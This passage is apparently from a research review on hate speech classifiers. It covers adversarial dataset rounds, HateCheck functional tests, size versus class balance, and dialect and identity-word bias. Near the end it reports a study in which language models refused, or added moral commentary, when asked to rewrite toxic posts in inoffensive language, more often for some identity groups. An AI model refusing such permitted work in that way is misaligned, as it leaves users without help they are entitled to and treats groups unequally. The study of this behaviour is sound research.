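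Fixed test sets give a clearer measure. The researchers set aside a tenth of each round's texts for testing, and about half of each test set came from annotators who had no texts in the training data. They adopted this rule after finding that performance dropped substantially on texts by unfamiliar annotators. Author bias can evidently arise even in a small team of annotators following the same instructions.

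The table shows macro F1 on the test set from each round. Every row is a RoBERTa model, so only the training data differs.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets (468,928 texts) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
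| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Round 1 only (about 8,900 texts) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Round 2 only (about 8,000 texts) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Round 3 only (about 8,000 texts) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Round 4 only (about 8,100 texts) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

A model trained on about 8,000 texts from round 2 scored 14 points higher on the round 4 test than one trained on 468,928 older texts. Size can't explain that difference. Writing texts to fool a model isn't enough to explain it either, because the round 1 texts were just as adversarial and slightly more numerous, yet a model trained on them scored only 0.52. Unlike round 1, round 2 included perturbations, gave writers a list of weaknesses to work from, and was split evenly between hateful and non-hateful texts. Vidgen and colleagues did not test the effects of these differences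 separately.

Nearly all of the improvement on the later tests came from adding round 2. Adding round 3 changed the scores by about a point in either direction, which is roughly how much they varied between repeated training runs.

For the model trained on the older datasets and rounds 1–2, the researchers repeated each round 1 text five times and each round 2 text a hundred times in the training data. This raised the model's score on the round 4 test from 0.72 to 0.75.

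The comparison with the older datasets is still somewhat unfair. Those datasets use different definitions, and some label toxicity instead of hate, whereas all the new texts follow one set of guidelines. The score of 0.45 on the round 1 test is also low because annotators wrote those texts to fool that model.

### HateCheck and what early models failed

An outside test would avoid some of these problems. Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck, a set of functional tests that each check one ability. To design it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They listed 59 abilities a classifier should have and kept the 29 they could test with short, unambiguous English texts. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

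The researchers wrote most of the texts as templates and filled in the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people, so that each group appears equally often. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain non-hateful texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". The non-hateful tests also cover negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", slurs that members of a group use about themselves, and counter speech, which quotes or mentions hate speech to object to it. Five annotators checked every text, and the researchers removed the few with weak agreement, along with any others from the same templates. That left 3,728 texts, 69% of them hateful.

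Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two of the datasets from the previous section and ran both versions on HateCheck:

| | Trained on Davidson and colleagues (24,783 tweets) | Trained on Founta and colleagues (99,996 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on the dataset's own test tweets | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on all of HateCheck | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Negated hate | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% |
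| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Hate with spaces added between letters | 43.9% | 37.6% |

Flagging every text as hateful would give an accuracy of 69%, higher than either model achieved. The models distinguished hateful from harmless swearing, but they mostly failed when a few words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. Training on four times as many tweets did not help, although the hateful share was similar in both datasets (5.8% and 5.0%). The model trained on the smaller dataset also had a weakness that did not show in its ordinary test score. On texts that differed only in the group named, it was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% of the time for every other group.

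Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the model trained on the older datasets to 95% for the model trained on those datasets and rounds 1–3. The model with only round 1 added caught 91% of the hateful texts but correctly classified just 67% of the non-hateful ones. With all three rounds added, these figures rose to 95% and 93%, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more texts as hateful.

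However, HateCheck favours classifiers trained on this dataset. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects, and the weaknesses that annotators exploited in round 2 resemble those that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 texts that appeared in both collections, ignoring capitals and punctuation, which is too few to matter much. The general similarity is a bigger concern, since both collections contain texts written to target the same known problems. Röttger and colleagues also caution that passing a functional test shows only the absence of one weakness. Passing doesn't show how a classifier will perform on ordinary tweets.

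### Comparing the datasets at equal size

In 2022, Röttger and colleagues compared samples of 20,000 texts each from this dynamic dataset, Founta and colleagues' tweets, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on one of these samples and then on a small number of posts in another language. The dynamic sample was about 54% hateful and the Measuring Hate Speech sample 50%, so these two were similar in class balance as well as size.

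With 20 Italian tweets added, the model trained on the dynamic texts scored 0.79 on the Italian part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the functional tests to ten languages. The model trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus scored 0.53. On real Italian tweets, the two scored 0.63 and 0.64. When there was little target-language data, the dynamic texts gave the best result on real posts in only one of the five languages, Spanish. At equal size, the choice of texts made a very large difference on functional tests but not much difference on real posts. The dynamic texts' particular advantage on functional tests may also explain part of the 35-point rise on the English HateCheck.

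The same study shows that more data can make a classifier worse on unfamiliar texts. When training started with the dynamic dataset, increasing the number of Arabic tweets from 20 to 2,000 raised macro F1 on other tweets from the same collection from 0.52 to 0.70. On the Arabic functional tests, it fell from 0.60 to 0.31 because the model had begun to label nearly everything non-hateful. The pattern was similar in Hindi, but scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian changed little. The Arabic and Hindi collections had the lowest shares of hate, 23% and 12%, compared with 32% to 42% in the others. This could explain the difference, but five datasets are too few to prove it.

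Khurana and colleagues tested size and hateful share more directly in *DefVerify*. They first trained models on six datasets and tested each model on HateCheck and on the other five. Training on the dynamic dataset gave the best results on both. The model trained on it caught about 90% of the hateful tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset and 95% of the hateful posts in HateXplain. To find out why, they made two reduced versions of the training set. One was about as large as Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the smallest of the other five. The other kept all the non-hateful texts but only enough hateful ones to make up 10% of the total.

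| Version | Hateful texts | Non-hateful texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 17,740 | 15,184 | 32,924 |
| Smaller, same balance | 7,537 | 6,463 | 14,000 |
| 10% hateful | 1,687 | 15,184 | 16,871 |

Shrinking the dataset to 14,000 texts lowered the results only slightly, but cutting the hateful share to 10% clearly hurt performance on the other datasets. Khurana and colleagues concluded that good results on other datasets require a large amount of hate speech in the training set.

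The second change did not test balance alone, because it also halved the dataset. Total size can't be the main reason for the drop, since the version with 14,000 texts was even smaller and did well. But the 10% version has both a lower share of hateful texts than that smaller balanced version and fewer than a quarter as many of them. A model may need a certain proportion of hateful texts, or just several thousand varied examples. A fourth version with 1,687 hateful texts and about 1,450 non-hateful ones would help to separate these explanations, because a model should do well on it if the proportion is what matters and badly if the number is.

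In the tests on other datasets, Khurana and colleagues measured only recall, which does not penalize false alarms. A model trained on 54% hate will tend to flag more texts than one trained on 10%. Some of the drop in recall may therefore come from the 10% model flagging fewer texts overall, which a lower threshold could partly correct.

### Choosing which texts to label

If composition matters this much, researchers might do better to choose their examples than to collect more. In active learning, they train a model on a few labelled texts and use it to select the unlabelled texts it classifies with the least confidence. People label those, the researchers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. As with the dynamic dataset, the effort goes into texts that are hard for the current model, but the annotators only label texts and don't write them.

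Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated active learning with two datasets that already had labels, hiding each label until the model selected that text. One dataset contained personal attacks on Wikipedia and the other abusive tweets. From each they made three pools of 20,000 texts, with 50%, 10% and 5% abuse. They started with 20 labelled texts and added 50 at a time. A compact version of RoBERTa needed between 170 and 300 texts to reach 90% of the macro F1 it had after training on all 20,000.

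The target of 90% of the full score is loose. On the balanced Wikipedia pool, the full score was 0.92, so a model could meet the target with 0.83, and many new models improve on their predecessors by less than that nine-point difference. Pretraining also explains much of the result, since random selection needed only 100 to 150 more texts to reach the same target in the two Wikipedia pools with little abuse.

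More surprisingly, on the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, active learning with no more than 2,000 texts reached a macro F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.807 for training on all 20,000. The model was mostly uncertain about abusive texts, so the selected set moved towards an even balance. Leaving out most of the harmless comments evidently helped. The 0.855 is the highest score from any stage of active learning, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. The abuse in both datasets is also mostly explicit, and Kirk and colleagues warn that implicit abuse may require more examples.

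### Merging datasets

Combining datasets also changes the composition of a training set. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, merged 13 datasets, keeping only English tweets and removing near-duplicates. They compared three training sets for each model: the single dataset with the best average result, a mixture of all the datasets cut to the size of that single dataset, and all the data combined. The scores are macro F1 averaged over twelve test sets. BERTweet and TimeLMs are models pretrained on tweets.

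| Model | Best single dataset | Mixture of the same size | All 58,213 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.583 (5,291 tweets) | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| BERT | 0.572 (2,099 tweets) | 0.614 | 0.679 |
| TimeLMs | 0.610 (1,147 tweets) | 0.640 | 0.707 |
| RoBERTa | 0.601 (1,147 tweets) | 0.628 | 0.697 |

The gains of 10 to 12 points between the first and last columns come from both the mixture and the larger training set, and the middle column separates the two effects. For BERTweet, ten of the twelve points came from the mixture and less than two from having eleven times as many tweets. For TimeLMs and RoBERTa, three points came from the mixture and seven from size, but these models started with barely a thousand tweets, a size at which adding data still improves performance quickly.

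Variety itself probably accounts for less than BERTweet's full ten-point gain, because the mixture had two other advantages. It contained training tweets from the same datasets as the test tweets, which a single dataset mostly did not, and Antypas and Camacho-Collados made half of its tweets hateful. About six of the ten points come from two of the twelve test sets, one on prejudice against East Asians (97% hateful) and one made up of what remained of Waseem and Hovy's tweets (78% hateful). The single dataset that BERTweet learned from was one-third hateful, so the model trained on it may have flagged too few tweets in those two sets.

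Independent evidence does suggest that variety matters, though. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) assembled training sets that each contained hate against one group, such as women, Muslims or Black people. To keep source and class balance constant, they drew equally from the same four datasets and fixed the hateful share at 30%. F1 on the hateful class was often above 0.70 when the training and test texts targeted the same group and below 0.40 when they did not. Models transferred better between groups in the same broad category, such as two religions. The training sets ranged from about 1,800 to 28,000 texts, so size could account for some of the differences between groups. Even so, a classifier trained on a large, well-balanced dataset can perform poorly on hate against people the dataset rarely mentions.

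### Rebalancing without new data

Collecting more hate speech is expensive, so researchers often try to correct the balance artificially. The evidence that this helps is mixed, partly because many comparisons change several things at once. Abusaqer and colleagues found that RoBERTa was 91.9% accurate with a balanced set of 267,000 texts and 90.7% accurate with an unbalanced set of 451,000. They say this challenges the assumption that more data is better. But the larger set had also gone through text cleaning, which had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy in another of their experiments, and accuracy is hard to compare between balanced and unbalanced data.

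Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, concluded from a regression that label balance matters more than training-set size for performance on other datasets. Almost all their F1 scores were close to 1.0, even when the training and test data came from different platforms. In a later version of the paper, they report that they could not reproduce their results three months later and that reviewers were concerned about overlap between training and test data. These experiments therefore don't support their conclusion, though it may still be right.

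Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, compared the common techniques of class weighting, SMOTE and text augmentation on six models and four datasets. Class weighting makes each mistake on the rarer class count for more during training. SMOTE creates artificial examples of that class by interpolating between real ones. Text augmentation produces altered copies of real posts by swapping in synonyms, introducing typing errors or paraphrasing. The researchers also gave the models grammatical information, such as the share of nouns and verbs in a post, but this mostly made little difference.

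On the largest dataset, which combines the other three, SMOTE with class weighting changed macro F1 by half a point or less for every model. This may be partly because the neural models' standard training already included some balancing. Text augmentation lowered the scores of all five pretrained models on this dataset by between half a point and four points. The smaller changes could be due to chance, since there was only one random split.

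The effects were larger on a collection of tweets from American extremist groups, in which much of the hate is implicit. SMOTE and class weighting cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 48.8%. Accuracy exaggerates the damage, since a model that gives more weight to the rarer class usually makes more mistakes on the common one. But RoBERTa's macro F1 also fell, from 0.48 to 0.40. Macro F1 fell for four of the models and rose for the two largest. One of those two was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which rose from 0.48 to 0.57.

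The oldest method in the study, a word-count classifier, had the most striking gain. On sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, text augmentation raised its accuracy from 89.7% to 98.2% and its macro F1 from 0.56 to 0.98. Nge and colleagues treat this as evidence that augmentation greatly benefits traditional models, but the gain may have another explanation. After augmentation, this classifier's accuracy and macro F1 are identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, which is very unlikely unless the test data was evenly balanced between classes. Only 11% of the real Stormfront sentences are hateful. The researchers say they augmented only the training data, but they also describe cross-validating this classifier within the training data. If the published scores come from that cross-validation, altered copies of the same sentence could have been in both the training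 and test parts, much as duplicated tweets were in Agrawal and Awekar's experiment.

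## Dialect and identity words: how labels carry bias into classifiers

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English used by many African Americans and some other people. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. They traced errors like this to training labels. In two widely used datasets, annotators had marked tweets in AAE as offensive or abusive far more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the gap.

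### How a harmless word becomes evidence of hate

The mechanism is easiest to see with words that name an identity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

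P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment with the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. "Atheist" was about as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so it was almost no help in predicting toxicity.

A word-count classifier gives each word in a text a weight and adds up the weights. A word's weight is high if it is much more common in toxic texts than in harmless ones. Most of the words in "I am a gay man" are common everywhere and have weights near zero, so "gay" determines the score. Dixon and colleagues used a neural network, which can take context into account, but it learns to do so only if the training data contains enough harmless uses of the word. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers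 predicted that "Some people are gay" was toxic and "Some people are straight" was not.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) collected 1.8 million online comments and found that 28% of those mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% overall. A classifier that treats such mentions as evidence of toxicity will therefore be right more often on average, but it will also wrongly flag more people who mention homosexuality harmlessly.

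### Dialect in the labels

Twitter does not record an author's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 60 million tweets with known locations to census data on the race and ethnicity of the people living there. The model uses the words in a tweet to estimate the probability that the tweet is in AAE, in white-aligned English, or in one of two other categories.

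Sap and colleagues then compared these probabilities with the labels in two datasets of tweets, the 2017 dataset from Davidson and colleagues and a larger one from Founta and colleagues. The probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first and 0.36 with "abusive" in the second. Its correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, and the latter fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a". In these datasets, AAE is therefore associated mainly with the labels for offensive or abusive language, and the association extends to hate speech mostly when researchers merge those labels with the hate speech label.

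According to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), 98% of the AAE tweets in the 2017 dataset have a toxic label (offensive or hateful), compared with 80% of other tweets. In Founta and colleagues' dataset, the figures are 84% and 26%. Annotators may not be the only cause. The 2017 tweets all contain a term from Hatebase, and some of those terms are common in everyday AAE. AAE tweets without a listed term could not enter the dataset as harmless examples.

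To isolate the annotators' part, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They divided workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk into three groups. The first saw only the tweet, the second also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group rated each tweet. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

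| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of the reductions are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But besides information about dialect or race, the second and third groups were told that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Some workers may have applied that rule, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on what annotators are told, but it can't show how much the information about dialect or race would have changed the labels without the rule. About three quarters of the workers were white, and annotators' own beliefs also affect such ratings.

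### What the classifiers learned

Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and calculated false positive rates for each label on held-out tweets:

| Training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset | Wrongly labelled hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 2017 dataset | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
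| Founta and colleagues | Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Wrongly labelled hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta and colleagues | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

On the 2017 dataset, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets even though its false positive rate for "offensive" was five times as high. Nearly all the AAE tweets were labeled "offensive", so a program that labeled them all "offensive" would also have been very accurate.

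However, the 46.3% is a share of all AAE tweets whose gold label is not "offensive", including those labelled hate speech. Calling a hate speech tweet offensive is a mistake, but it does not penalise a harmless tweet. By the 2021 counts, about 2% of the AAE tweets in this dataset have a harmless label and 4% have the hate speech label. Hate speech therefore makes up roughly two thirds of the AAE tweets not labelled offensive, compared with under a quarter for the other tweets in the dataset. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 46.3% and 9.0%.

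Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. The average predicted probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. For "abusive", the averages were 24.6% and 11.4%. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the figures show how the predictions differed between the groups but not how often the classifiers were wrong.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test with five Twitter datasets. They trained a word-count classifier on each and applied it to tweets by users whose language was predominantly black-aligned or white-aligned according to the Blodgett model.

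| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's 2016 follow-up | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
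| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the follow-up dataset, but its ratio is no better than those of the other datasets. Racism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the only label that classifiers gave more often to white-aligned tweets (0.3%) than to Black-aligned tweets (0.1%). Most of the racist tweets in that dataset are about Muslims, so the classifier trained on it had learned little about words connected with Black people.

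### Noisy dialect estimates and different rates of offence

These comparisons depend on a rough estimate of dialect. Random errors in the estimate would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. Circularity is a more serious worry, because the Blodgett model infers dialect from words. If it relies on the same words that classifiers treat as abusive, some of the gap comes from the method itself. Sap and colleagues checked this by removing the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculating the correlations, almost all of which persisted.

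They also used tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, which avoids the dialect model. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.1 by dialect. The ratio may be smaller because African American authors write many of their tweets outside AAE, but the dialect result could also be partly circular.

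The two groups of tweets may also really differ in how often they are offensive. Sap and colleagues assume they do not. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tried to reduce this problem by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. The n-word with a final "a" appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned and 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech, so the gap reversed. With Founta and colleagues' dataset, the figures were 91.2% and 93.0%.

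Multiplying these rates by how often each group uses the word shows that the word accounts for about two fifths of the original gap in hate speech labels for both classifiers, so most of the gap has other sources. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' dataset labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. This gap is slightly smaller in percentage points than the gap for all tweets, but the ratio is higher, at 2.7 instead of 1.8.

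Whether the part of the gap due to the n-word counts as bias depends on what the word means in those tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber note that African Americans typically use this spelling innocuously. If so, a classifier that labels nine in ten such tweets hateful is usually wrong, and it treats the groups unequally because it ignores who is using the word. A stricter test would compare pairs of texts that say the same thing in two dialects, so that differences in content couldn't explain differences in scores.

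### Measuring errors by group

The simplest subgroup measure is the false positive rate gap. For a group g,

FPR(g) = FP(g) / (FP(g) + TN(g))

Gap = FPR(g) − FPR(everyone else)

An overall F1 can hide this gap entirely. Two hypothetical classifiers could be tested on 500 hateful posts, 200 harmless posts in AAE and 2,000 other harmless posts:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 400 | 400 |
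| Harmless AAE posts flagged | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Other harmless posts flagged | 80 (4%) | 60 (3%) |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate gap | 6 points | 17 points |

Classifier B wrongly flags twice as many posts in African American English (AAE) as Classifier A, but it makes 20 fewer mistakes on other posts. The totals are the same, so accuracy and macro F1 are identical.

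The gap has two weaknesses, which are that it depends on the threshold and that it is calculated as if the gold labels were correct. If annotators wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and a classifier repeats their mistake, the result counts as a true positive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) therefore treats the measured false positive rates for AAE as lower bounds.

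Borkan and colleagues addressed the first weakness with measures based on AUROC, which needs no threshold. Subgroup AUC is the AUROC for texts about one group only. It can be perfect even when the group is at a disadvantage. Suppose a classifier gives two harmless comments about gay people scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and two toxic ones 0.8 and 0.9. It gives two harmless comments about other subjects 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones 0.5 and 0.65. In each set, the toxic comments score higher than the harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1.0. But a threshold of 0.4, which correctly separates the comments about other subjects, would flag every comment about gay people.

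A second measure, BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative), reveals this by comparing toxic texts about other subjects with harmless texts about the group. The toxic text scores higher in only one of the four such pairs in the example (0.65 against 0.6), so BPSN AUC is 0.25. A third, BNSP AUC, compares harmless texts about other subjects with toxic texts about the group, which shows whether a classifier tends to miss the toxic ones. This matters too because Yoder and colleagues found that classifiers often miss hate against groups they were not trained on.

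### What mitigation achieved

Rebalancing worked fairly well for identity words. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the most affected words, until the toxic share for each word matched the overall share among comments of similar length. On 77,000 test sentences made from templates, the differences in false positive rate between identity words shrank by 29%. AUROC on ordinary comments stayed almost the same (0.960 before and 0.959 after). Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages.

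Borkan and colleagues compared an early version of Perspective API with a later one that had been rebalanced in this way. On template sentences, the early version's subgroup AUC for "gay" was already 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.57. The later version raised BPSN AUC to 0.84. On real comments, rebalancing helped mainly with short ones, where the imbalance had been greatest. It did not improve results for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom the developers had added no data, so this kind of rebalancing evidently helps little beyond the words on the list.

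Dialect bias is harder to correct because a dialect is spread over many words. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* reweights the training tweets to weaken the influence of phrases that correlate strongly with a label, then fine-tunes BERT on them. It reports a significant reduction in racial bias. However, it measures bias by how often the classifier gives negative labels to tweets in each dialect group, so the reduction could mean that the classifier wrongly flags fewer tweets or that it misses more hateful ones.

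Xia and colleagues used adversarial training. One part of their network turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a second predicts toxicity from those numbers, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict dialect from them. During training, the first part learns to produce numbers that help predict toxicity but not dialect. On Founta and colleagues' dataset, the false positive rate for abusive language in AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Xia and colleagues report these rates only for AAE tweets, so their results do not show how far the gap with other tweets closed.

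The method failed on the 2017 dataset, where the corresponding rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about the method, but the shortage of harmless tweets shows that this dataset is poorly suited to measuring or repairing dialect bias.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several automated debiasing methods with changing the labels. They used RoBERTa and Founta and colleagues' dataset, with abusive and hateful tweets merged into one toxic class. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets labelled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier then rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets,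 about 12%.

| Training data or method | False positive rate, AAE | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Training adjusted for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
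| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Relabelling gave the best result on both tests and lowered F1 by less than a point. Training on only the hardest third of the tweets reduced false positives on AAE but worsened the ratio between African American and white authors, so reducing bias by dialect does not guarantee reducing it by race. Training on a random third, with no attempt to remove bias, still lowered the ratio from 1.74 to 1.60. Compared with that, the 1.53 for relabelling is a modest improvement.

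The relabelling method also has a built-in weakness. GPT-3 often removed the disputed words, turning the n-word into "guy", for example, and the classifiers that judged the rewritten tweets were trained on the same doubtful labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. They warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators.

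The original classifier also flagged 65% of harmless tweets that contained a swear word. A training method that discouraged reliance on swear words cut this to 44%, but F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Swear words are good evidence of toxicity in this dataset, so a classifier that ignores them raises fewer false alarms but also misses more toxic tweets.

### Group disparities in newer systems

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) still bases its argument about dialect on studies published between 2018 and 2022. More recent measurements mostly concern related tasks. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so influence how it writes. The tests used paired texts in African American and mainstream white English, including machine translations and versions written by people. The reward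 models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the African American texts, and they often scored the mainstream version of a pair higher. Because the texts are paired, these results are much less likely than those from 2019 to reflect a difference in how offensive the two groups' posts are.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best-performing emotion detection models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in texts with many features of African American English (AAE), and wrongly detected joy less often. GPT-4o-mini missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in AAE texts as in other English texts. A moderation system that uses anger as a warning sign could inherit this bias even if its hate speech labels were sound.

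Language models also refuse to work with hateful text more often when it concerns some identities than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite toxic posts in inoffensive language. The models refused or added moral commentary for about 3% to 32% of posts, depending on the model and dataset. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among these responses as in the original data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex.

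These are refusals, not classification errors, and another language model counted them. The refused posts also tended to be more toxic than average. Im and colleagues' ratios do not adjust for this, so posts about nationality may have triggered more refusals partly because they were more toxic. But toxicity can't fully explain the refusals, because the refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1% when the researchers translated the English posts into Chinese, had them rewritten in Chinese and translated the results back.

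## Annotators who disagree: the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Most hate speech datasets keep only one gold label per post, so users can't tell whether an outvoted annotator was careless, applied a stricter standard or had a different idea of what hate speech is. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from about 50,000 comments, kept every annotator's answers and used a statistical model to estimate how strict each annotator was. This is useful only if annotators differ a lot and in consistent ways, and two earlier lines of research suggest that they do.

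### How far people disagree

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected 541 German tweets about the European refugee crisis. Two of six annotators, all of whom knew the published definitions, labelled each tweet, and their agreement was only 0.38 (Krippendorff's alpha). The researchers then asked 56 internet users to decide whether each of 20 tweets from the set was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and to rate how offensive it was. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

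Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. The definition did not consistently raise agreement, but it did make people more willing to ban tweets (33% of answers, compared with 18% without it), apparently because they used it to answer both questions.

One result looks at odds with the low alphas. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.895. Both results can be true because averaging cancels out individual differences. If r is the reliability of one annotator, the Spearman-Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average over n annotators:

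Reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, an average over 28 people has a reliability of 0.90, close to the correlation that Ross and colleagues found. An average over three people has a reliability of 0.50. Measuring fairly precisely how hateful people find a tweet therefore takes a much larger group than the usual panel of three.

### Beliefs and identity

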